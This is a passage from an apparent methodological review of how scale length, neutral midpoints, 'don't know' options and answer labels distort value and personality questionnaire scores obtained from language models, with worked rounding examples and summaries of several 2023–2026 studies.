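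Rounding is a separate problem. Suppose a model judges each item as a position between 0 and 1 and always picks the nearest available answer. Among the PVQ-RR items that Rozen and colleagues reproduce, one about never annoying anyone measures conformity, and one about having a strong state that can defend its citizens measures security. Suppose the model's judgement is 0.68 for the conformity item and 0.72 for the security item.

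| Scale | Conformity (0.68): rating | Conformity: normalised score | Security (0.72): rating | Security: normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points, 1 to 4 | 3 | 0.67 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 points, 1 to 5 | 4 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 6 points, 1 to 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 7 points, 1 to 7 | 5 | 0.67 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 11 points, 0 to 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 |

The conformity score ranges from 0.60 to 0.75 across the five scales, although the judgement never changes. The six-point scale also turns a difference of 0.04 between the items into one of 0.20, while the other four scales show no difference. Adding points reduces the largest possible error, which is half a step, or 1/[2(n − 1)] on a scale with n points. This is 0.17 on four points, 0.10 on six and 0.05 on eleven. But adding points doesn't improve every score. For the conformity item, the five-point scale has a larger error than the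 four-point one.

Averaging the several items in a value score can remove some of the error, because their rounding errors may partly cancel. Repeating an item helps only if the answers vary. At temperature zero, the model in the example would normally give the conformity item a 4 every time. If it instead answered 4 in 60% of runs and 5 in 40%, the mean would be 4.4, which converts back to exactly 0.68. First-token scoring would give the same result from one pass. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports that, for the seven models that exposed their probabilities, means over 30 sampled answers correlated at .999 with probability-weighted ratings. Neither method guarantees that a model divides its probability between neighbouring digits in the right proportion.

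A model may also answer differently because the scale is longer or shorter. The European Social Survey's *ESS mode change response scale report* (2024) separately examines how precisely people's answers on 3, 5, 7 or 11 points measure an attitude and which number a given attitude turns into. Under the rounding rule, a model's answer of 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 implies a judgement between 0.65 and 0.75, which should become 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. If the model answers 2 or 6 instead, rounding cannot explain the difference.

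### Scales of 2 to 10 points

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) compared scales of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points on three open-weight models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. It used each scale in both polarities, with the highest number meaning agreement in one and disagreement in the other.

The researchers selected 360 items about gender from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which uses questions about short scenes to test whether a model relies on stereotypes, and 158 from OpinionQA, which contains questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They turned the answer options into statements, such as "The boy is bad at math", and asked the models how much they agreed. Each model answered every version ten times at a temperature of 0.7.

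On BBQ, scale length had no systematic effect on the bias score, which runs from −100% for consistently counter-stereotypical answers to +100% for consistently stereotypical ones. Few comparisons between scales were statistically significant. The average scores across all scales, on scenes with enough information to answer, were +3.7% for Mistral, +6.2% for Llama and +5.0% for Gemma.

Scale length did affect how the models distributed their answers. Half of the BBQ scenes do not contain enough information to answer the question, so the correct response is that nobody can tell. An agreement scale has no such option, so Merzlyakova and colleagues counted the midpoint of an odd scale, or the two central answers of an even one, as correct. By this measure, accuracy fell on longer scales. Some of the fall may come from the scoring rule, because a model that picked digits at random would be correct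 half the time on a four-point scale but only one time in nine on a nine-point scale.

The same caution applies to their measure of strong stereotyping, which counts answers above 0.6 on a range from −1 to +1. Random digits would pass that threshold 20–25% of the time on each scale with four or more points, and half the time on a two-point scale. On the unclear scenes, 24.4% of Gemma's answers passed it, although its average bias was almost zero (−0.1%). The researchers concluded that extreme answers in opposite directions had cancelled out, but Gemma's figure and Llama's 22.3% are close to what random answering would produce, so they are weak evidence of strong opinions. Mistral's 34.7% is harder to explain as random answering.

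Scale length had a clearer effect on answers to the opinion questions. The researchers measured the distance between a model's answers and those of the American public, from 0 for identical distributions to 1. Answers on two-point scales matched the public's much worse than answers on longer scales, while results from four points upward were fairly stable. Length mattered more than polarity overall, but reversing the polarity of the two-point scale changed Llama's distance by 0.137, compared with an average distance of only 0.171 over all the scales. Gemma's answers leaned toward agreement on two-point scales. Mistral occasionally answered "3" on a two-point scale, with the explanation that it saw no difference, which suggests that the scale lacked an option for its answer.

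The scoring may partly explain the stability from four points upward. The researchers averaged the ten ratings of each statement, which removes some rounding error. They then rescaled the averages for each question's statements to add up to 1, which hides any tendency to rate all the statements higher or lower by the same factor.

Merzlyakova and colleagues emphasise reversals in model ranking between answer formats, not scale lengths. With the original multiple-choice answers, Mistral was closest to the public, at a distance of 0.306, and Gemma was furthest, at 0.371. With agreement scales, Gemma was closest, at 0.157, and Mistral was furthest, at 0.233. The researchers attribute part of the overall drop in distance to the scoring, so these figures do not show that agreement scales measure opinions better.

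These agreement statements resemble the second half of the MFQ-30 more than the portraits of the PVQ, and all three models were small. If the pattern carries over, choosing between five, six and seven points would matter less than cutting the scale to two. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) used only "agree" and "disagree" for its moral-value questionnaires. Its reasons include that models often use intermediate answers inconsistently and may choose the middle one without engaging with the item. Two answers were enough for its purpose of telling endorsement from rejection.

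Two-point scales would be a poor basis for a value profile. Suppose a model answers 5 on every benevolence item of the PVQ, 4 on every security item and 3 on every power item. All three answers indicate some resemblance, so on a two-point version the model would presumably answer "like me" every time, and the three values would tie.

### Favourite numbers

Two points may be too few, but models do not use very long scales evenly. Dai and Wang (2026) studied this in *Beyond 0–100* using confidence ratings. Seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered questions from tests of general knowledge, mathematics or common misconceptions, and rated their confidence in each answer. Dai and Wang compared five scales for these ratings.

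Because the test questions have correct answers, the researchers could measure how well a model's confidence ratings separated its right answers from its wrong ones. They divided this measure by the model's performance on the questions to get a ratio called metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means the ratings lose none of the available information.

| Scale | Number of points | Average efficiency, seven models |
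|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 6 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 11 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 21 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 51 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 101 | 0.76 |

The 0–20 scale was best for every model, and the 0–5 scale was worst. The gain over the usual 0–100 scale was sometimes small. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95, and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. The advantage was the same size at higher temperatures in the two models that Dai and Wang checked.

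The researchers attribute this to models' tendency to produce certain number tokens. On the 0–100 scale, each of the six main models used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78–92% of its answers. Gemini rated its confidence at 100 in 68.4% of cases but was right in only 79% of them. When the researchers asked for a number from 3 to 38, the models gave a multiple of five 58–68% of the time, although only 7 of the 36 numbers in that range are multiples of five. Many answers also fell well outside the range, up to 21.2% for one model.

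They then looked at the token probabilities of two open-weight models. On the 0–100 scale, 92–94% of the probability they examined was on multiples of five, compared with 67–70% on the 0–20 scale. Dai and Wang suggest that multiples of five are more common in the text that models learn from. The probabilities confirm the preference but don't show what causes it. They were almost certain to match the written answers, because at temperature zero a model outputs its most probable token.

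Other lengths work better for other tasks. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales for grading text and found that models and people agreed most closely on 0–5. It did not include 0–20, and it allowed fractions, so its 0–5 scale had more than six possible answers. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) tested one model, Qwen2-72B, as a judge of creativity. Five points gave a weak rank correlation of 0.22, compared with −0.07 for three points and 0.01 for seven.

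None of this identifies a best length for a value questionnaire's scale. A model's rating of benevolence has no correct answer to check it against, and matching human ratings is not the goal if the purpose is to learn how the model differs from people. A preference for particular numbers could still affect the scores. Suppose a model tends to answer 5 when an item gives it little to go on. This habit would push its normalised score toward 1.00 on a scale from 1 to 5, seeming to show complete endorsement of the value, but toward 0.80 on 1 to 6, 0.67 on 1 to 7 and 0.44, just below the middle, on 1 to 10. The confidence experiment does not show whether models prefer particular numbers on short scales with a verbal anchor at every point.

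### Unused answers

Models can also leave part of a short scale nearly unused. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, compared answers from 6,245 Korean adults with answers from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which imitated 1,300 personas (short descriptions of fictional people). The questionnaire had 14 items about using computers and mobile devices, each with four possible answers from "not at all" to "very much". People chose the lowest answer 21.5% of the time for computers and 13.7% for mobile devices, while the model chose it 0.2% and 0.3% of the time.

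The researchers analysed the answers with a Rasch model, which places people and items on a common line from low to high. It also estimates thresholds, the points at which two neighbouring answers become equally likely. Because so few answers fell in the lowest category, the estimation did not reach a stable solution for the computer items. A test designer who had only the language model's answers would probably have merged the two lowest categories. In the human data, the same merger would have placed 25.8% of people at the bottom of the computer scale, up from about 14%, and made it harder to tell respondents apart.

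Conventional statistics did not reveal the problem; Cronbach's alpha was about .94 for the model, close to the human values. Reversing the order of the answers raised the model's use of the lowest answer to only 0.3–0.4%, and adding details about each persona's devices and internet use raised it to about 1.3%. Missing information was not the whole problem, because the model still underused the lowest answer for 25 personas who were described as not having used the internet in the past month. It chose that answer for 17% of the computer items and the second lowest for 75%, whereas people in the same position chose the lowest for 78%.

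The PVQ has a similar pair of answers at its low end, "not like me at all" and "not like me". A model that softened its rejections in the same way would answer 2 instead of 1 on power items but still answer 5 on benevolence items. The gap between the two values would shrink from four points to three, even after centring.

Song and Hong did not vary the number of points. The effect of a longer scale would depend on why the model avoids the bottom. If it avoids only the most extreme wording, extra points help, because the lowest answer it will give has a normalised score of 0.33 on four points, 0.20 on six and 0.10 on eleven. If it avoids the bottom third of any scale, its lowest score stays between 0.33 and 0.40 at all three lengths, and the longer scale just has more unused answers. People do something similar. In *The Effect of Rating Scale Length*, Kutscher and Eid (2020) describe how respondents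 ignore the extra categories when a job-satisfaction scale offers too many.

The confidence ratings suggest that models may also stay near familiar numbers. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of their scale from 0 to 60, still defining it as no confidence, the models kept answering near 100. The middle 90% of one model's answers covered only 3.1% of the available range.

Other studies have also found that models avoid extreme answers when they imitate people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) audited 37 models on three Likert instruments from organisational psychology and found that the models' answers varied too little, though it cautions that the problem may be specific to that field. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) had a model predict Europeans' answers to questions about retirement. When the model was given only a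 person's demographic details, its predictions clustered around the population average. Adding about 175 of the person's other survey answers made the predictions more varied, but too few of them were extreme.

When a model imitates someone it has little information about, moderate answers are the safer guess. This does not apply when it answers a value questionnaire as itself, but some models still avoid the extremes. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compared models' answers with those of Europeans, found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 and a large Mistral model favour the middle of the scale. The small models that Merzlyakova and colleagues tested often took a side even when the scene gave them no basis for one, so models differ in which part of the scale they leave unused.

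## A neutral midpoint and a "don't know" option

When researchers report that a model favours the middle of a scale, they may mean any of four things. A neutral answer, such as "neither agree nor disagree", takes neither of two opposed sides. A middle degree, such as "moderately", is halfway along a scale that runs from none of something to a lot of it, so choosing it still affirms something. The numerical centre of a scale with an even number of points falls between two answers, so an average can equal it but a single rating can't. "Don't know" is outside the scale and produces missing data instead of a rating.

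| Questionnaire | Neutral answer | Middle degree | Numerical centre | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ | none | none | 3.5, between "a little like me" and "somewhat like me" | only in the European Social Survey |
| MFQ-30, relevance half | none | none | 2.5, between "slightly relevant" and "somewhat relevant" | none |
| MFQ-30, agreement half | none | none | 2.5, between "slightly disagree" and "slightly agree" | none |
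| MFQ-2 | none | 3, "moderately describes me" | 3, the same answer | none |

None of these questionnaires has a neutral answer, so a researcher who adds one is using a modified instrument. The MFQ-2 is the easiest to misread because its middle answer has a normalised score of 0.50, which would mean neutrality on an agreement scale. On the MFQ-2, it means that a statement, for example about loyalty, describes the respondent moderately well. An answer of 1 expresses no attachment, and no answer expresses opposition.

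An average score at the scale midpoint doesn't show that a model chose middle answers. Meyer and colleagues found that models' estimated personality traits clustered near the midpoint of 3, but a model that answers 5 to every item of a balanced inventory also gets a trait estimate of 3.

A neutral answer and "don't know" are also easy to confuse. Merzlyakova and colleagues treated missing information as neutrality when they counted the midpoint of an agreement scale as the correct response to questions that nobody could answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares the preferences that models state with those they show in their choices, separated two kinds of non-committal answer. Instead of picking a side, its 24 models could reply "equal preference", which expresses indifference, or "depends", which means that the question lacks context. On the stated-preference questions, individual models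 gave one of these two replies between 48.2% and 100% of the time, and Qwen-3-8B mostly chose "depends". A value questionnaire with one neutral answer would record both replies as the same number.

### How a middle answer can flatten a profile

Suppose a model switches to a new neutral answer on a share w of its ratings, whatever the item. If s is a value's normalised score before the change, its new score is

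s′ = (1 − w)s + 0.5w

With w = 0.4, a benevolence score of 0.80 falls to 0.68 and a power score of 0.30 rises to 0.38. The gap shrinks from 0.50 to 0.30, and centring the scores can't restore the original gap.

A model might instead move only its mild answers to the new midpoint. For example, on a four-point agreement scale it might answer "strongly agree" for benevolence, "agree" for security and "disagree" for power, which gives normalised scores of 1.00, 0.67 and 0.33. If the two mild answers move to the midpoint, the scores become 1.00, 0.50 and 0.50, and security no longer ranks above power.

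Adding a neutral answer can also widen the differences between scores, because it renumbers the other answers. "Agree" becomes the fourth of five answers instead of the third of four, so if the model never chooses the neutral answer, the scores become 1.00, 0.75 and 0.25. The gap between security and power grows from 0.33 to 0.50, although the model's three answers are the same. A neutral answer therefore flattens a profile only if the model chooses it often enough to outweigh the renumbering.

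### The World Values Survey experiment

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, tested such changes on 62 questions from the World Values Survey, with scales of 3 to 10 points. They used nine models: Gemini 1.5 Pro, four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four other small open-weight models. Each model answered 12 versions of each question 25 times, for a total of 167,400 interviews across all models.

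In some versions, the researchers reversed the order of the answers, removed "don't know", added a sentence urging the model not to refuse, or added or removed a middle answer. They removed the middle answer from each scale with an odd number of answers, and had another model write a suitable one for each scale with an even number. Other versions changed the question with typos, synonyms or a paraphrase, and one combined a paraphrase with the reversed order.

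To compare a changed version with the original, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k)

Here p_k and q_k are the shares of runs in which the model gave answer k under the two versions. If a model chose "very important" in 15 of 25 runs and "rather important" in 10 under one version, and chose them in 20 and 5 runs under the other, the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.10. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and Rupprecht and colleagues reported how often it was zero.

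The first three columns of figures below give the share of questions with a divergence of zero. The last three show how far the average answer moved, in scale points, when a middle answer was present. Negative numbers mean a move toward the centre.

| Model | Order reversed | "Don't know" removed | Middle answer changed | 3 points vs 2 | 5 points vs 4 | 11 points vs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
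| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69% | 76% | 55% | −0.33 | −0.47 | −1.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 73% | 60% | −0.28 | −0.22 | −1.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 39% | 27% | −0.50 | −0.18 | −0.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 81% | 53% | −0.02 | −0.28 | −1.08 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 47% | 68% | 55% | −0.15 | −0.16 | −0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 48% | 45% | +0.42 | −0.23 | −2.28 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 53% | 81% | 45% | +0.30 | −0.26 | +1.60 |
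| Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 11% | 16% | −0.05 | −0.28 | +0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 11% | 3% | +0.16 | −0.53 | +0.78 |

The percentages exaggerate how sensitive the erratic models are. Even with an unchanged prompt, a model with an 80% chance of giving one answer and a 20% chance of giving another would produce the same split in two sets of 25 runs only about 14% of the time. The two smallest Llama models varied a lot from run to run, so their low percentages are weak evidence of the answer scale's effect. Phi, Mistral and Yi gave the same answer every time on the ten-point questions, so their answers more likely changed because of the new version.

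All nine models' answers moved toward the centre when a scale had five points instead of four. Only those of Gemini, Llama-70B, Llama-8B, Mistral and Yi did so at every scale length. Rupprecht and colleagues associate this consistent shift with larger models, but Mistral and Yi are both smaller than Llama-8B. Qwen is about Mistral's size, and its answers moved away from the centre on the shortest scales.

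The inward shifts may be larger than they look, because the distances are measured in scale points and adding an answer pushes the others outward. If each distance is measured from the centre of its own scale, a model that kept giving the same answers would seem to move outward by up to half a point. This could explain all three outward shifts on the shortest scales, but not Phi's outward shift of 1.60 points on the longest.

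On the 11-point scales, every model except Llama-1B chose the middle answer significantly more often than if it had picked at random. A model with moderate opinions would also do this, so the result is only weak evidence of bias.

When a survey doesn't offer "don't know", some people without an opinion choose the middle answer, which survey researchers call opinion floating. No model did this consistently. Llama-70B's and Gemini's answers barely moved. On the ten-point questions, Llama-8B's answers moved 2.46 points toward the centre, but Yi's moved 2.95 points away from it.

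Removing the "don't know" option changed the number of ratings more than their average position. On questions about how fairly elections are run, Qwen answered "don't know" or gave an invalid answer in 91.3% of runs when the option was available, but gave a rating every time when it was removed. The PVQ and the MFQ-30 normally have no such option, so a model that would have declined to answer can end up with a complete value profile.

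Removing "don't know" also affected questions on which models hadn't used it. Mistral gave no rating in 6.5% of its original runs, but its answers changed on 19% of the questions. Johnson noticed something similar with PaLM. On a question about the importance of family, removing the rarely chosen "not at all important" might lower the probability of "very important" from 84% to 75% and raise that of "not very important" from 7% to 15%. If the removed answer had been irrelevant, the remaining answers would have kept their relative probabilities.

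Rupprecht and colleagues found that models have a recency bias, a tendency to pick the answer listed last. They had expected models to favour the first answer, as people do in written surveys. When the first answer was moved to the end of the list, all nine models chose it more often. Eight chose it between 5% and 189% more often, and Llama-8B chose it more than 20 times as often.

Part of this increase may come from "don't know", which moved from the end of the list to the beginning. Llama-8B's share of runs without a rating fell from 18.8% to 1.7%, and Qwen's from 40.0% to 8.1%. A model's rate of "don't know" answers can therefore depend heavily on where the option appears, so this rate is a poor measure of how often the model lacks an opinion.

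Most models, though not Gemini, kept their answers through the changes less often on ten-point questions than on shorter ones, so Rupprecht and colleagues recommend short scales. But shorter scales did not always do better. With the order reversed, Llama-70B kept its answers on 33% of the three-point questions and 60% of the four-point ones. The survey also uses different scales for different topics, so the topic could explain some of the difference. In addition, a model whose answers vary between runs is less likely to reproduce a distribution exactly when those answers can spread over ten options.

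These models date from 2024, and no one seems to have repeated the test of middle answers on current models. The closest newer work, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), tested the order of the answers instead. It found that flipping the answer scale moved normalised averages by about 0.20, but it used Phi-3-mini, a small, old model.

### Do models react as people do?

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, had earlier compared the effects of such changes on models with their known effects on people. They gave nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys, labeled the answers with letters, and took 50 samples per question. The middle-answer and "don't know" tests each used 126 pairs of questions.

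When a survey drops the middle answer, people who would have chosen it tend to move to the mild answers on either side. Six of the nine models also gave more mild answers, by 12 to 26 percentage points. Llama 2 13B moved slightly the other way, and two models did not change significantly. A model that picked at random would give 10 points more mild answers, because they go from two of five options to two of four. All six models exceeded that, though Llama 2 70B rose by only 12 points.

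The results for "don't know" were weaker. Adding this option draws some human respondents away from the middle answer. Five models also chose the middle less often, but only by 1.6 to 4.3 points, and picking at random would produce a drop of 3.3 points. Three models showed no significant change, and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the middle answer 12 points more often.

The models also reacted to changes that people mostly ignore. Jumbling letters within a question's words changed the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's use of mild answers by 16 points, compared with 20 points for removing the middle answer. A shift in the same direction as people's is therefore weak evidence that a model treats a neutral answer as people do. No model matched the human pattern on all five biases that Tjuatja and colleagues tested.

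### What happens without a neutral answer

Leaving out the neutral answer can also distort a profile. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes a model that wrote balanced, multi-perspective answers to all 84 of the paper's political prompts. Tests such as the Political Compass require the respondent to agree or disagree, so they don't allow such answers. According to the paper, the left-leaning scores in earlier studies may reflect how models answer when forced to choose, rather than an underlying political orientation.

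The argument applies to the PVQ and the MFQ-30, which also force a choice. But if a model picks the same side whenever it has to choose, that is arguably a leaning too, and it could affect users who ask for a one-word verdict. Balanced prose and one-sided ratings may both accurately describe how the model behaves in different situations.

A test of social bias suggests that leaving out an option to decline often makes little difference. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added "skip" to yes-or-no questions and "prefer not to answer" to choices between two options. The models chose these options, but their preferences rarely shifted by more than 5 percentage points, and when they took a side, they split their answers much as before.

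If value questionnaires work the same way, how abstentions are scored could affect a profile more than whether they are allowed. Suppose a model abstains on 40% of the items for every value. Leaving those items out should hardly change the scores, but coding them as the midpoint shrinks every gap between values by 40%, as in the formula above.

### Models that avoid the ends of the scale

Ratings can bunch toward the middle even on a scale without a middle answer. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet score clock drawings, which are used to screen for cognitive impairment. The scale runs from 0, for a drawing not recognizable as a clock, to 5, for an accurate one. Human raters' scores for the 597 drawings were spread almost evenly over the six options.

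GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Errors at the ends of the scale can only go inward, so any imperfect rater makes some of these. But GPT-5 erred toward the middle on 34.0% of all drawings, compared with 25.6% for an image-recognition model trained on the task. GPT-5 did use the top score, but it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to only 22 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Gemini and Claude showed the same pattern more strongly.

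Showing GPT-5 five scored examples for each point on the scale raised its accuracy on the best clock drawings from 22% to 52%, but on the worst ones only from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical vocabulary from the prompt, in case it was making the model cautious, lowered accuracy on the best drawings to 5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn to avoid extreme ratings from the human preferences used in their training, though they did not test this. Clock drawings have correct scores and value items do not, so we can't expect the same figures on the MFQ-30. But both scales run from 0 to 5, and the clock results show that compression can occur on a scale with no middle answer.

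Models can be biased toward the middle number even without an item to rate. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), which studies how models pick numbers, found that 3 was the most common choice from 1 to 5 in 30 of 33 conditions with instruction-tuned models. On the MFQ-2, 3 means "moderately describes me". If the bias carries over to questionnaires, a model with no view on an item would appear to endorse it moderately. The PVQ's six-point scale has no single middle number to pick.

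When models imitate survey respondents, their ratings also vary less than people's do. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, the standard deviation of the median model's ratings was 0.55 times the human figure on a work-performance questionnaire and 0.47 times on a work-engagement one. In Song and Hong's study of digital skills, the standard deviation of estimated skill levels was 0.64 to 0.75 times the human figure, but the range covered by the middle half of respondents was 0.73 to 1.23 times the human range. The missing variation was mostly at the extremes, so these models were not simply giving everyone a middling score.

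### Why a flat profile can look human

A model that chooses answers near the middle of a scale can seem similar to people because those answers are never far from anyone's. Suppose equal numbers of people give each of the six PVQ answers to an item. A model that answers 3 is on average 1.5 points away from them, and a model that answers 6 is 2.5 points away. Two people picked at random differ by 1.94 points on average, so the model that answers 3 is closer to people, on average, than they are to each other.

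*People Are Not Just Their Countries* applied a distance of this kind to real data, including the PVQ-21. It compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. To score alignment on each question, it divided the distance between the model's answer and the person's by the number of possible answers, then subtracted the result from 1. In the example above, the model that answers 3 would score 0.75, another person 0.68, and the model that answers 6 would score 0.58.

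On the questions that all ten models answered, average scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.745. Claude Opus 4.7, Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the paper describes all three as favouring the middle of the scale. Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large also agreed more with people who gave moderate answers than with people who gave extreme ones. The three models may hold views closer to those of Europeans, but a habit of giving middling answers would also raise their scores.

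The researchers also calculated how closely a hypothetical model that always picks the exact centre would align with each social group. Its pattern of alignment did not explain their main findings about which groups the real models resemble, so those findings are more reliable than the overall scores. These scores cover many opinion questions besides the PVQ items, and they do not measure how well a model's ranking of values matches the human ranking.

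A similar problem can arise with the MFQ-30. A model that alternates between 2 and 3, regardless of the item, scores 15 out of 30 on every foundation. The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* form lists average scores for politically moderate Americans of 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity. The model's scores differ from these by an average of 3.1 points, or about half a point per item, which could pass for a fair match. The Norwegian study's models similarly came close to human averages after failing its attention items. But the model's identical scores don't reflect the differences between foundations, which are as large as 7.9 points among the moderates.

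## Words, digits and letters as answer labels

An answer label is what a respondent gives to choose a scale point. For a language model, it can be a phrase, a digit or a letter. The table shows six ways of labelling the answers to the PVQ item "It is important to him to be rich".

| Format | Answers in the prompt | Output that means "like me" |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | not like me at all / not like me / a little like me / somewhat like me / like me / very much like me | like me |
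| Digits only | a number from 1 to 6 | 5, if the model takes 6 as the high end |
| Digits, every point worded | the same six phrases, numbered from 1 for "not like me at all" up to 6 for "very much like me" | 5 |
| Digits, only the ends worded | 1 = not like me at all, 6 = very much like me | probably 5 |
| Letters | A = not like me at all, B = not like me, and so on up to F = very much like me | E |
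| Signed digits | −2 = not like me at all, −1 = not like me, 0 = neither like me nor unlike me, +1 = like me, +2 = very much like me | +1 |

Removing the inner verbal anchors could change PVQ scores because the official scale is unbalanced. On that scale, a model that weakly endorses a value would answer 3, "a little like me". If the prompt labels only the two ends, 3 is just below the middle and implies mild disagreement, so the same model might answer 4. A 6 for benevolence would have no similar reason to change, because its label remains. Scores for weakly endorsed values could therefore rise by a point while those for strongly endorsed values stay the same, and centring doesn't correct this. No experiment described here measures this effect, but it is a reason for caution when comparing the results of Rozen and colleagues, who labelled only the ends, with those of Segerer, who labelled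 every point.

Signed digits fit the PVQ badly. The PVQ has six answers, but a range from −2 to +2 allows only five, so the version in the table replaces the two mildest positive answers with a neutral one. A range from −3 to +3 without a zero would keep all six, but it would label "a little like me", a positive answer, as −1.

### Why a label can change a model's answer

*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) describes a standard account of how people answer survey questions: they understand the question, recall relevant information, form a judgement and match it to one of the answers. The wording of the answers affects the matching step. A model does the matching by choosing tokens, and a token's probability depends on more than the survey item.

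Each token has a prior probability, which is how likely the model is to produce it regardless of the item. Suppose a model's judgement of an item favours 4 over 5 by 60% to 40%, but its prior for 5 is twice its prior for 4. Multiplying each share by its relative prior gives 0.6 × 1 and 0.4 × 2, which rescale to 43% for 4 and 57% for 5. The most probable rating is then 5, even though the model's judgement favours 4.

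A model also has to match digits and letters to their meanings. On the PVQ, 4 means "somewhat like me" only because the prompt defines it that way. A model that doesn't use the definition may follow the usual convention that bigger numbers mean more, which is wrong on a reversed scale.

Phrases carry their own meaning, but they also have prior probabilities. In tests on Google models from 2022, Johnson scored the World Values Survey's answer phrases without the content of any question and found that they were not equally likely, with "very important" at an advantage. A high score for the importance of family could therefore come partly from the phrase's prior probability. Johnson adjusted the later results for these priors. Current models may favour other phrases.

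The PVQ's verbal anchors also overlap. "Not like me at all" and "not like me" start with the same word, so a program that looks only at the first token can't tell them apart. A program that scores whole phrases also has to count the probability that the answer stops at the end of the phrase. Otherwise, "not like me at all" can never score higher than "not like me", the shorter phrase it begins with, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

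Anchor wording matters even when the model never sees the scale. Some researchers let a model answer in its own words, then use software to find the scale point whose anchor is closest in meaning. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, anchors that described behaviour in natural language worked substantially better than formal survey phrases, so the PVQ's short, similar anchors might be hard to match reliably.

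### An early test with 2,500 layouts

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) tested 2,500 layouts of the Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire with 44 items and a five-point scale. They used every combination of five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of label and two scale directions. The labels were digits, capital or small letters, and capital or small Roman numerals. No layout used only words as labels.

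The researchers concluded that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered consistently. Its trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 across the layouts, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 between people. Labels made little difference on average. The largest effect was on extraversion, where scores were 0.14 points lower with digits than with the other four kinds of label.

Their results for GPT-4 Turbo are less reassuring. Its standard deviations ranged from 0.72 to 0.87, so its scores varied about as much between layouts as people's scores vary from person to person. Huang and colleagues still considered it satisfactorily consistent because its scores were not spread evenly over the possible range.

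A model could also strongly prefer one label even though the average effect of labels is small. Each label's average combines scales on which 5 means strong agreement with scales on which 1 means strong agreement. A model that favours the digit 4 would agree too much on the first kind and disagree too much on the second, and the two errors would largely cancel. Reverse-keyed items also cancel some of the error. The PVQ has no reverse-keyed items, so nothing cancels the error when a researcher gives it in only one direction.

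Averages also hide problems that arise only when certain layout features are combined. Of GPT-3.5's 2,500 results, 77 were far from the rest. The researchers report that nearly all of these came from layouts in Arabic or Chinese with digits in descending order. The description can't be exact, because only 50 layouts fit it, too few to account for nearly all 77 results. The researchers attribute these results to GPT-3.5's trouble connecting digits with their meanings in these languages.

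A consistent score may still not measure what it is supposed to, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Meyer and colleagues later found that each model's response bias was stable within an inventory, and a stable bias can make a score consistent.

### Separating the label from the verdict

A model that answers "no" to a moral question may be rejecting the proposal, favouring the word "no", or favouring the option listed last. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026; not the Huang who led the personality study) separated these explanations using twenty moral dilemmas and ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models ran in 23 configurations, which differed in how much the models reasoned before answering. The experiment took 1.35 million calls, most in July and August 2026.

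For each dilemma, the model was asked in one conversation whether it approved of an action and in another whether it opposed that action. A model that treats the two questions as opposites says "yes" to one and "no" to the other, so it should say "yes" half the time. Huang measured departures from this on a scale from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes").

With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" first, which corresponds to answering "no" about 95% of the time. The reported effects imply a score of −0.48 when "no" came first, or about 74% "no". Averaging the two scores cancels the effect of the order and leaves the effect of the word. Half the difference between them is the effect of the position:

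word = (−0.91 − 0.48)/2 ≈ −0.70

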